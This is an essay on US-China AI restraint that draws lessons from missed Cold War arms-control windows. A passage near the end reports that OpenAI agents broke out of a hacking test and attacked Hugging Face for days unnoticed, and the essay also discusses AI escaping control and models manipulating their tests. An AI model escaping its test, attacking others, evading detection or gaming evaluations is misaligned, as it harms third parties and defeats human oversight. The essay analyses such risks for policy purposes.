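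Once the tests are finished, engineers can put the warheads under the nose cone of a missile, where satellites can't count them. Inspectors would have to look under the cone to check a ban on deployment, but the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

Finishing the tests also changed what each side would gain from a ban. After the United States completed its programme in the summer of 1970, a halt to test flights would have left it with a proven weapon and the Soviet Union with none, so Moscow no longer had any reason to accept a ban.

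Some American officials said it was already too late in 1969, because the Soviet Union had flight-tested its large SS-9 missile with three warheads and might deploy it without further tests. Krepon points out in *Why MIRV?* that those warheads were only forerunners of MIRVs.

On 9 April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge that both countries suspend deployment of new strategic weapons at once. The resolution did not bind Nixon. Later that month, in Vienna, the two governments made these offers:

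| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on site | Required | None |

The American terms would have let the United States go on making a missile it had nearly finished testing, but would have barred the Soviet Union from testing one. The Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union catch up on testing, and nobody could have checked the ban on production without visiting factories. Kieninger argues that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added on-site inspection to make sure the Soviet Union would refuse. The American military said it needed inspectors, but the White House had advice that they were unnecessary.

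The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers and left out MIRVs. Nixon and Kissinger expected the American lead in warheads to last. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973, started deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. The totals below use somewhat different counting rules, but the trend is clear:

| Strategic warheads | United States | Soviet Union |
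|---|---|---|
| 1968, when American tests began | about 4,200 | about 1,200 |
| 1972, by the White House's count | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |
| 1990, as declared for START I | about 10,600 | about 10,300 |

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) rejects this account and says that everyone involved in the decision knew what would follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* similarly points out that the Senate had warned Kissinger and that he ignored it.

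It is less clear that a ban was within reach. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the negotiation. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. The means of checking a ban certainly existed until 1970. But the White House was unwilling to accept one, and nobody tested whether the Soviet Union would have.

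### The limits that came later

Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 trying to limit Soviet MIRVs. He first suggested that the Soviet Union stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had already deployed. He privately called this proposal "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, turned it down. In November 1974 the two countries agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs, far more than either had at the time.

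The ceiling became part of the SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979 (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). Its negotiators got round the problem of the nose cone by agreeing that if a type of missile had flown with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries agreed in 1981 to keep to it informally, according to *End of New START* by the Vienna research centre VCDNP.

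A ban on MIRVs came within reach only after the Cold War. In January 1993 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned them on land-based missiles and cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads. By then inspectors could look at the front end of a missile, which the Soviet Union had refused to allow in 1970. But Russia's parliament did not approve START II until 2000, and made its approval conditional on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. When the United States left that treaty in June 2002, Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it, and the ban never took effect.

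New START, signed in 2010, let each country decide how to spread its 1,550 deployed warheads among its missiles and bombers. By 2014 the United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, though many could carry up to three. Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its own.

That treaty is no longer in force either. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to respect the limits but stopped providing the information the treaty required and continued to refuse inspections, according to the American nonprofit NTI. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The White House press secretary said this sounded "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, but Washington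 never formally replied.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump called the old treaty "badly negotiated" that day and asked for a new one (DW, 2026). His administration also wants China to take part, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). China, which has far fewer warheads, has long refused such talks.

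The United States and Russia can now legally put more warheads on missiles they already have, which is much quicker than building new missiles. START II would have banned this for land-based missiles, and a flight-test ban in 1969 might have kept multiple-warhead missiles from ever becoming usable.

### The hydrogen bomb test that nobody delayed

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission discussed whether to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested that countries promise each other not to develop it. They thought such a promise could work without inspectors, because no country could be sure the weapon worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect the test. No one had presented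 this idea to President Harry Truman when he approved development in January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting.

The chance to ban the hydrogen bomb returned in 1952, when a State Department panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles tried to prevent the first full-scale test, due that autumn. They argued that the bomb couldn't be developed without testing and that there might still be time to agree on a ban. Galison and Bernstein found in *In Any Light* (1989) that the panel had no support in Washington. Truman wanted to delay the test until after the presidential election, but his advisers said even that short delay would be too wasteful. The United States exploded the device on 1 November, three days before the vote.

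McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a great opportunity may have been missed. Such a ban would have worked only before the weapons existed, so it was "then or never". Bundy didn't claim that Stalin would have accepted it, and he thought that by 1952 the project had too much technical success and political support to be stopped.

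The United States would have risked little by asking Stalin for a mutual ban. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York, who compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to catch up. It also had many more atomic bombs to rely on in the meantime. York's conclusion was about the technical risk, but Bundy thought that any president who held back alone and then saw the Soviet Union succeed would have suffered terrible political damage, which is a reason to seek a mutual ban instead.

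Testing, which was meant to keep the United States ahead, may also have helped the Soviet Union catch up. Researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that fallout from the 1952 explosion may have revealed to Soviet scientists that the fuel had been strongly compressed, which was the essential secret of the design. Other accounts doubt that Soviet scientists learned this from the debris. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb of the same general type in November 1955.

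### From a complete test ban to a partial one

In March 1954 a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. Public pressure for a test ban grew. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva and stopped testing while they negotiated.

Most kinds of nuclear test could be monitored from a distance. In March 1961 the physicist James Fisk told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that there was an estimated 60–90% chance of detecting an explosion of only 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons under the sea near the Soviet Union or China (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). Underground tests were harder to detect because small ones look much like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded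 frequent visits as a cover for spying.

The two sides came close to an agreement in early 1960, when they discussed banning all but small underground tests. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of 1962 they had carried out about 240 more tests, nearly as many as in all the years before the moratorium. One Soviet test, at about 50 megatons, was the largest man-made explosion ever.

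In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to nuclear war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

That December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, believing that American negotiators had hinted this would be enough. The United States had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven, but neither side compromised further.

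The gap between three and seven inspections was smaller in practice than it looked. Suppose that seismographs recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Seven visits would have a 53% chance of finding at least one test, and three visits would have a 27% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Three visits would therefore still have made repeated cheating risky. But Kennedy had to persuade the Senate, and he wasn't sure it would accept even seven.

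In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and agreed within two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty needed no inspectors. President Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban, covering only atmospheric tests, in April 1959, but Khrushchev had rejected it.

| Nuclear tests | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | about 195 | about 80 |
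| During the moratorium | 0 | 0 |
| September 1961 to the end of 1963 | about 155 | about 140 |
| 1964 onwards | about 680 | about 495 |

These figures leave out 24 joint American and British tests. The two superpowers carried out about twice as many tests after 1963 as before. The safeguards that Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs kept American weapons designers at work, and they tested the small warheads for the first MIRVs underground. A complete ban in 1963 would have made those warheads much harder to develop, so missing that chance helped create the later need to limit MIRVs.

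In 1996, after more than 2,000 nuclear tests, countries finally agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. By then the five main nuclear powers had all stopped testing. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

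### From abolishing the bomb to limiting its spread

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb fuel, and would license and inspect the rest. No country would be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

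Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

Each plan would have left one side exposed during the transition. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. History News Network describes the American government's approach as international control that rested on an implicit American monopoly. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its atomic weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The two countries never agreed on the order of steps, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

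Stalin probably would not have signed any version that stopped the Soviet programme, which he had made a priority in August 1945. A less ambitious deal might have suited him better. Another article in The New York Review of Books points out that American leaders never seriously considered letting the Soviet Union have bombs while limiting the number on both sides. Because so few bombs existed then, the limit could have been far lower than any that followed, but without inspectors neither side could have counted the other's bombs.

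The next broad agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the world had nearly 40,000 warheads, up from about ten. The treaty let the five keep theirs in return for a promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants.

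The treaty still achieved a good deal. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and nearly every other country has joined the treaty. But the inspections Baruch had wanted for everyone became compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons, and no international authority took over the production of bomb fuel.

### Why the later deals were smaller

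In all three cases, an early agreement would have kept governments from acquiring weapons, whereas later negotiators had to persuade them to give up weapons they already had. By the time governments negotiated seriously, their armed forces had built plans around the weapons, and the leading country wanted to stay ahead. Negotiators therefore looked for limits that left most existing weapons in place, such as a ceiling on launchers or a ban on more countries acquiring the weapons.

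Verification also changed from detecting tests to counting the warheads on each missile. Foreign governments could see a test flight or a hydrogen bomb explosion from far away, but they couldn't count warheads that way. A cap on AI training could lose its usefulness similarly, because a finished model is far easier to hide than the training run that produced it.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the later deals because they compare treaties that governments signed with proposals that they didn't. If Stalin would have refused every offer, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recovered more than was available in 1946. The three cases were also chosen because the later deal was smaller, so they can't show how often this happens, and the treaty of 1987 is a counterexample.

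Late limits can also lead to cuts. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, partly because of treaties that at first only set ceilings. Today's total is still more than a thousand times what it was when Baruch presented his plan, and no treaty now limits most of these warheads.

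## What reopened those talks, and would the same things work for AI?

When rivals returned to a failed negotiation, at least one side always had a new leader, and they usually settled on something easier to check. Crises, money and the balance of power mattered in some cases and hardly at all in others. The last column of the table shows the time from the first formal session to signature, except for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it starts from the first American draft in August 1965.

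| Later agreement, and what had failed | Shock in between | New leader | Need to save money | Rough parity | Easier to check | Length of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, 1922 (British–German talks, 1912) | First World War | Yes | Strong | Britain and US only | No change | 12 weeks |
| Partial test ban, 1963 (complete ban, 1960) | Cuban missile crisis | Yes | Weak | No | Yes | 4 years 9 months |
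| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (Baruch Plan, 1946) | China's first bomb, 1964 | Yes | Weak | No | Yes | 2 years 10 months |
| SALT II ceiling on MIRVs, 1979 (ban on MIRVs, 1970) | None | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | 6 years 7 months |
| Missile treaty, 1987 (walk in the woods, 1982) | War scare, 1983 | Yes | Strong in Moscow | Both had missiles in Europe | Yes | 6 years |

New leaders appear in every row, but this is weak evidence because arms races usually outlast leaders. Three new American presidents took office between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The link between a new leader and a deal is strongest in 1987, when Gorbachev overruled his generals to get one. Parity looks unnecessary, since Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 and the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States in 1963.

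Ease of checking probably matters more. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. But better inspection seldom explains why a later deal succeeded. Checking became easier because governments asked for less. They left out underground tests in 1963, exempted the five nuclear powers from inspection in 1968, and capped MIRVs in the 1970s instead of banning them. The exception came in 1987, when the rivals accepted far more inspection and got a stronger deal than the one they had missed.

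The four nuclear agreements took an average of five years, and START I took nine. For most of that time, at least one government didn't want the deal on offer. Once both sides wanted a deal, the Moscow talks on the test ban took less than two weeks, and the missile treaty was ready nine months after Gorbachev separated it from the rest of his package.

### When both sides are hurting

In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) explains in general terms why talks stall for years and then move quickly. He argues that enemies begin serious negotiations only when both believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate" and both see a way out. In such a stalemate, neither side can win by escalating, and the deadlock is painful for both. Seeing a way out means thinking that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps because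 it shows both sides that things could get much worse.

El Salvador's civil war is one of his examples. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but couldn't bring down the government. The rebels learned that the population would not rise up to join them, and the country's elite learned that the army could not protect them or defeat the rebels. Álvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, thought serious talks became possible at that point.

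Expected harm can also bring parties to negotiate. According to Zartman, the talks that ended apartheid in South Africa began in 1990 because both sides expected a catastrophe, not because of the casualties they were already suffering. This matters for AI because people who want restraint are mostly trying to prevent a future disaster.

Zartman's theory also partly supports the fear of missing a window. Ripe moments can last a long time, but failing to use one often makes it pass sooner, because the two sides lose faith in negotiation or regain hope of winning.

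The theory's main weakness is that people usually identify a ripe moment afterwards. Zartman accepts that it can't predict when one will come. Pain can also make a government more stubborn, as it did in 1983, when the arrival of American missiles led the Soviet negotiators to walk out. Four years later the same missiles helped bring about a treaty, so knowing that a government is in pain is little help in predicting whether it will reach an agreement.

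Some critics go further and call the idea circular, since a moment seems to count as ripe only if talks succeed. Zartman replies that before talks succeed or fail, observers can look for signs such as leaders admitting that they can't win or can't bear further losses. Experienced diplomats still get this wrong. In June 1991 James Baker, the American secretary of state, visited Belgrade and decided that Yugoslavia's leaders didn't yet feel enough danger to negotiate seriously. War began within a week. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated peace in Bosnia, called Baker's judgement "a crucial misreading".

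By Zartman's signs, the AI race isn't ripe. Neither government has admitted that it can't win, and racing is making many people rich. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, AsiaOne reported. A government that sees its lead as protection has no reason to feel stuck. The way out is also unclear, because nobody has agreed how to check compliance with a limit. But ripeness depends on what leaders believe, and beliefs can change much faster than missiles or data centres, so the lack of a ripe moment in December 2026 doesn't mean there won't be one in 2028, or justify doing nothing until then.

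### Shocks that made rivals race faster

A frightening event doesn't always bring rivals together. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States sped up its missile programmes and set up both NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 long-range missiles ready to fire, when it actually had four. The United States built much of its arsenal in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 long-range missiles.

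The first Soviet atomic test had a similar effect, prompting Truman to approve work on the hydrogen bomb.

The Cuban missile crisis pushed the superpowers toward arms control but also spurred a Soviet buildup. In June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the two sides agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and they signed the test ban that August. But Soviet leaders also resolved never to be so outgunned again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen long-range land-based missiles in 1962 and more than 1,300 by 1970, although some of this expansion had been planned before the crisis.

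The difference seems to depend on what leaders think the shock has revealed. Leaders who think a rival is pulling ahead want to speed up, while those who see a danger that neither side controls have more reason to talk. AI has already had a shock of the first kind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Trump said it should be a wake-up call for American industry. An AI accident could have the same effect if each government blamed the other's carelessness and concluded that it needed better AI to defend itself.

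### Years of talks, months of progress

If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow by about half in 12 weeks, the length of the Washington Conference, and about 3.3-fold in nine months, the length of the final phase of the missile talks. Over the full six years of those talks, they would grow about 16,000-fold. Shortages of chips and electricity would almost certainly prevent that, but even a small fraction of that growth would make the negotiators' initial threshold useless.

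When extended to cover a late start, Gan's model implied that the two countries would have to pause within about 11 months of AI matching machine-learning engineers. Negotiations at the 1987 pace would take nine of those months, and inspectors would still need to get into the data centres afterwards. Governments could meet that deadline only if they had settled most of the terms beforehand.

Small agreements can move much faster. In September 2026, American and Chinese economic officials met in New York to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings, and within days the two presidents agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. They agreed quickly partly because neither side had to give anything up.

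### Companies that sell to the public

Governments owned the missiles and bombs they bargained over, but private companies develop most frontier AI, and hospitals, banks and ordinary people use it. A government that wants to limit AI has to control firms that may object, without cutting off their customers.

Governments have reached agreements under these conditions before. In September 1987, nine months after talks began, they agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs, gases that private companies sold for use in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The largest producer, DuPont, already supported an international limit, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets inspectors into civilian chemical plants. The chemical industry helped design the inspections, but those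 talks took more than a decade.

Neither case closely matches AI. No country thought CFCs would give it military supremacy, and by 1993 the Cold War was over and few generals still valued chemical weapons. Armies and customers both want more frontier AI, and if it were limited, labs would have no substitute to sell that would earn as much. The cases do show that private ownership alone doesn't prevent an agreement.

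The companies can also act together when their government asks. In early October, Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI safety signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). That same week, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

### A race that could end before the talks do

Nuclear rivals could still negotiate decades later because neither had destroyed or defeated the other. Countries competing over AI might not have that chance. If people lose control of a powerful system, there may be no government left that can enforce a treaty. If one country gains a decisive lead, it has no need to bargain, and its rival has nothing to offer.

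A large lead isn't always decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it neither stopped the Soviet programme nor forced Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan. Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system could help design a better version of itself, which could turn a short lead into a long one. The American monopoly therefore offers only limited reassurance that a lead in AI wouldn't be decisive.

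The two technologies also differ in how a disaster might start. Nuclear war would begin with someone deciding to launch, even if a false alarm had misled that person. A dangerous AI system could do harm while its developers were still testing it, before any government had decided to use it.

Whether rivals eventually agree depends heavily on the risk that something no agreement can undo happens first. Suppose that in each year of a race they have a 10% chance of signing an agreement. If nothing else can end the race, they will sign eventually, after ten years on average. If there is also a 5% chance each year of an irreversible outcome, two-thirds of races end in an agreement. If that risk is 20%, only a third do. These figures are invented, but people who think late agreement is normal and people who think delay is fatal disagree largely about the yearly risk of an irreversible outcome.

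### The races that historians get to study

We can misjudge from history how high that number was for nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had responded to it, there would be no 1987 treaty to cite as evidence that rivals can race first and agree later. We know how the nuclear race turned out only because its participants survived, so we can't infer from their survival how likely it was.

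People also remember successful talks better than failed ones. Arms control makes up a tiny part of military history. Coe and Vaynman examined three cases in which rivals mostly failed to agree, and those cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Arms races can lead to war, as the one between Britain and Germany did, but anyone who starts with a list of treaties will find a long race before many of them and may conclude that long races lead to treaties.

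Other omissions make early agreement look rarer than it is. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to keep all military bases and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica. In 1967 the superpowers signed a treaty against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, about seven months after each had proposed a draft. Neither country had such weapons in orbit, so there was little to give up. These treaties get less attention than START I because they prevented arms races instead of ending one. Zartman notes that researchers have done few if any studies of early settlements, so the claim that agreement normally comes late may partly reflect which agreements they chose to study. But these treaties covered places where neither country had much to gain, which isn't true of AI.

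### What makes AI easier

The United States and China could achieve most of the restraint on AI by themselves, whereas the Washington Treaty needed five signatures and the 1996 test ban treaty still can't take effect until nine more countries ratify it. Because few factories make advanced chips, the two governments could also make it hard for a third country to take their place.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which they feared could lead to war between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this well, because it required much more of other countries than of the two that drafted it. Washington and Beijing might likewise want an agreement to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states long before either would limit its own labs. This wouldn't slow the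 race between them, but it would require them to track chips and agree on which models are dangerous, and they would need to do both to limit their own labs later.

The concentration of chip supply is of limited use because it mostly favours one side. The United States and its allies control the key machines and designs, and China is trying to escape that control. Bessent told reporters that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own supply, although he thought China was many years behind. If China succeeds, both countries would have to open their factories to inspectors.

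The two countries also share some of the danger. Analysts told ABC News that AI-assisted terrorism could hit either country and that an out-of-control AI system would threaten both, though they disagreed about how likely this was. They expected modest steps and no substantial cooperation soon. A shared danger can bring governments together only if both believe in it, and in 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew that hydrogen bombs worked.

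Rivals might also have more time to negotiate than the speed of AI research suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what it can do. An army, for example, might have to retrain its officers before a better model made it much stronger. If the researchers are right, a rival with better AI could take years to gain a practical advantage from it.

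This is a good argument against assuming that the first country to build a stronger model wins at once. It applies less well to accidents, because a system that escapes from a test doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Slow adoption also wouldn't stop algorithms from improving or people from copying released models, so the deal available after those extra years could still be weaker.

### Did the incidents of 2026 work like a crisis?

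On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes this as the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly. It reports that more than a thousand agents coordinated the escape and that the attack went on for several days before anyone noticed.

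The attack changed the debate in the United States. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, recounts that Amodei cited it in September when he called for pacing. But *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that little about the hack was new, and asks why it got attention when earlier events had not. The question is hard to answer, which suggests that nobody can rely on the next incident to change minds.

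Two months after the disclosure, the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. They had already decided in May to resume talks on AI, so despite the suggestive timing, the attack can explain at most what they chose to discuss. The attack didn't lead to limits. In November Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither side has explained how their understanding on military AI will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

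This isn't surprising by Zartman's test, because the attack didn't hurt both sides. An American company's agents attacked another American company, and China lost nothing. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that a Chinese open model even helped with the defence. Beijing could easily see the attack as proof that American labs are careless. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, doesn't seem to count it as a crisis between the two countries, since its September article, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), urges them to get into the habit of talking before one happens.

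More may still come of OpenAI's disclosure. The test ban followed the Cuban crisis by nine months, and nine months after the disclosure will be April 2027. But Kennedy and Khrushchev could draw on almost five years of test-ban talks, including a half-finished compromise. The United States and China have never negotiated a limit on AI development, so even if a crisis frightened them both, their diplomats would be starting from very little.

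An incident also has to become public before it can persuade a rival. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that whoever reports a failure makes everyone else safer but bears the burden alone, and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. They conclude that the two countries can cooperate on containing cyber incidents without slowing AI development. The events of 2026 fit that conclusion better than the hope that a frightening incident would lead to a treaty.

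The most worrying possibility is that only a disaster would convince both governments, and that it would be too large to recover from. Wagman therefore wants them to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more skilful attempts by models to manipulate their tests. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. This promise is easier to make than an immediate cap because it requires little of either country when they sign. Keeping it would be harder, since each government would have to slow down before anything terrible had happened, while racing still looked advantageous.

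## What can be done now to keep a later agreement possible?

Governments that won't yet promise to slow down, even conditionally, can still fund work that would let them do so later. They can keep track of chips, develop inspection tools and learn to recognise a dangerous model. All of this costs money now, and they may never need it.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Let p be the chance that restraint proves necessary, and V the value of having it in that case. Let q₁ be the chance that restraint is still possible if nobody prepares, and q₂ the chance if somebody does. Preparation that costs c is worthwhile when

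p × (q₂ − q₁) × V > c.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose p is 10%, V is $10 trillion, and preparation raises the chance that restraint is possible from 30% to 40%. Preparation is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion.

Doubling p, V or the gap between q₁ and q₂ doubles the estimated value of preparation. People argue most about p and V, but even if p were 1%, preparation would be worth $10 billion. The gap matters most because it is the difference between two guesses and can easily be close to zero or negative.

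| Situation (p = 10%, V = $10 trillion) | q₁ | q₂ | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window would stay open anyway | 90% | 92% | $20 billion |
| The window could go either way | 30% | 40% | $100 billion |
| The window has almost closed | 1% | 2% | $10 billion |
| Preparation alarms the rival | 30% | 25% | −$50 billion |

People who are sure that a late agreement will come, or that it is already too late, therefore have less reason to prepare than people who don't know. But measures that require few resources still pass the test in the first three rows. In the fourth row, preparation does harm even if it requires none.

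The cost c also includes more than money. Preparation might delay useful AI, or give officials powers that they later abuse.

### From forests to AI

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines decisions that weigh development against environmental costs that aren't yet known.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland worth 100. The forest is equally likely to be worth 180 or nothing, and scientists will know which in a year. By waiting, the government can keep the forest if it is worth 180 and clear it if it is worth nothing, which gives an average of 140. Waiting is therefore better than clearing now unless a year's lost harvest is worth more than 40. A government that compares only the farmland's value with the forest's average value of 90 will clear too much forest.

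Irreversible action is still sometimes justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that immediate development is right if it brings enough benefit.

With AI, the irreversible mistake could be a failure to act. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) analyses a similar problem with a polluted lake. A government that treats the sewage can stop if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it lets the pollution continue past a critical point, the fish may never come back. Nobody knows in advance when that point will come, and the same is true of Barnett's point of no return.

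*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that keeping a choice open is useful only to someone who will learn more and can still act on it. A government therefore needs to be able to judge how dangerous a model is, so that it knows when to use its power, and to keep track of the chips, because it can't do much without that.

Researchers can learn some things about powerful AI models only by building them, much as an oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. This is an argument against halting development too early, but not against keeping a register of chips, which doesn't stop anyone from learning.

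### Keeping the chips countable

Two of Barnett's five recommendations concern the supply of chips. One is for governments to find existing stockpiles and crack down on smuggling. They could require that new chips work only once their location has been verified, using a device that the owner can't switch off. The other is to discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

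Second, governments should keep chip production in a few places. At a minimum, Barnett would limit exports of chip-making machines to countries likely to accept inspections later.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published 23 recommendations in 2026 that overlap with these. It wants the US export-control office to keep a register of AI chips, and it supports a bill that would require chips to report their location.

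Barnett says the whole package would impose relatively small costs today, but chip makers would lose some customers, and restrictions on machines would give China another reason to build its own, which would make production less concentrated. None of the five recommendations would stop algorithms from improving or companies from releasing models, so the package would only delay the point at which an agreement is no longer possible.

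### Giving governments the means to judge

Barnett also wants companies to report their models' abilities, their accidents and their stocks of chips. Government inspectors could work permanently inside the labs, as they do at American nuclear plants.

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose building up this kind of knowledge while avoiding strict rules for now. They start from the possibility that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what rules it will need, and a competent regulator takes years to build. They conclude that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparing, even if a particular measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

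They would first require companies to publish their safety policies and privately report more sensitive facts to the government, then add independent auditors. Reporting can be a very light burden. By their account, an abandoned Biden-era rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, better security at the labs and a reserve of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency.

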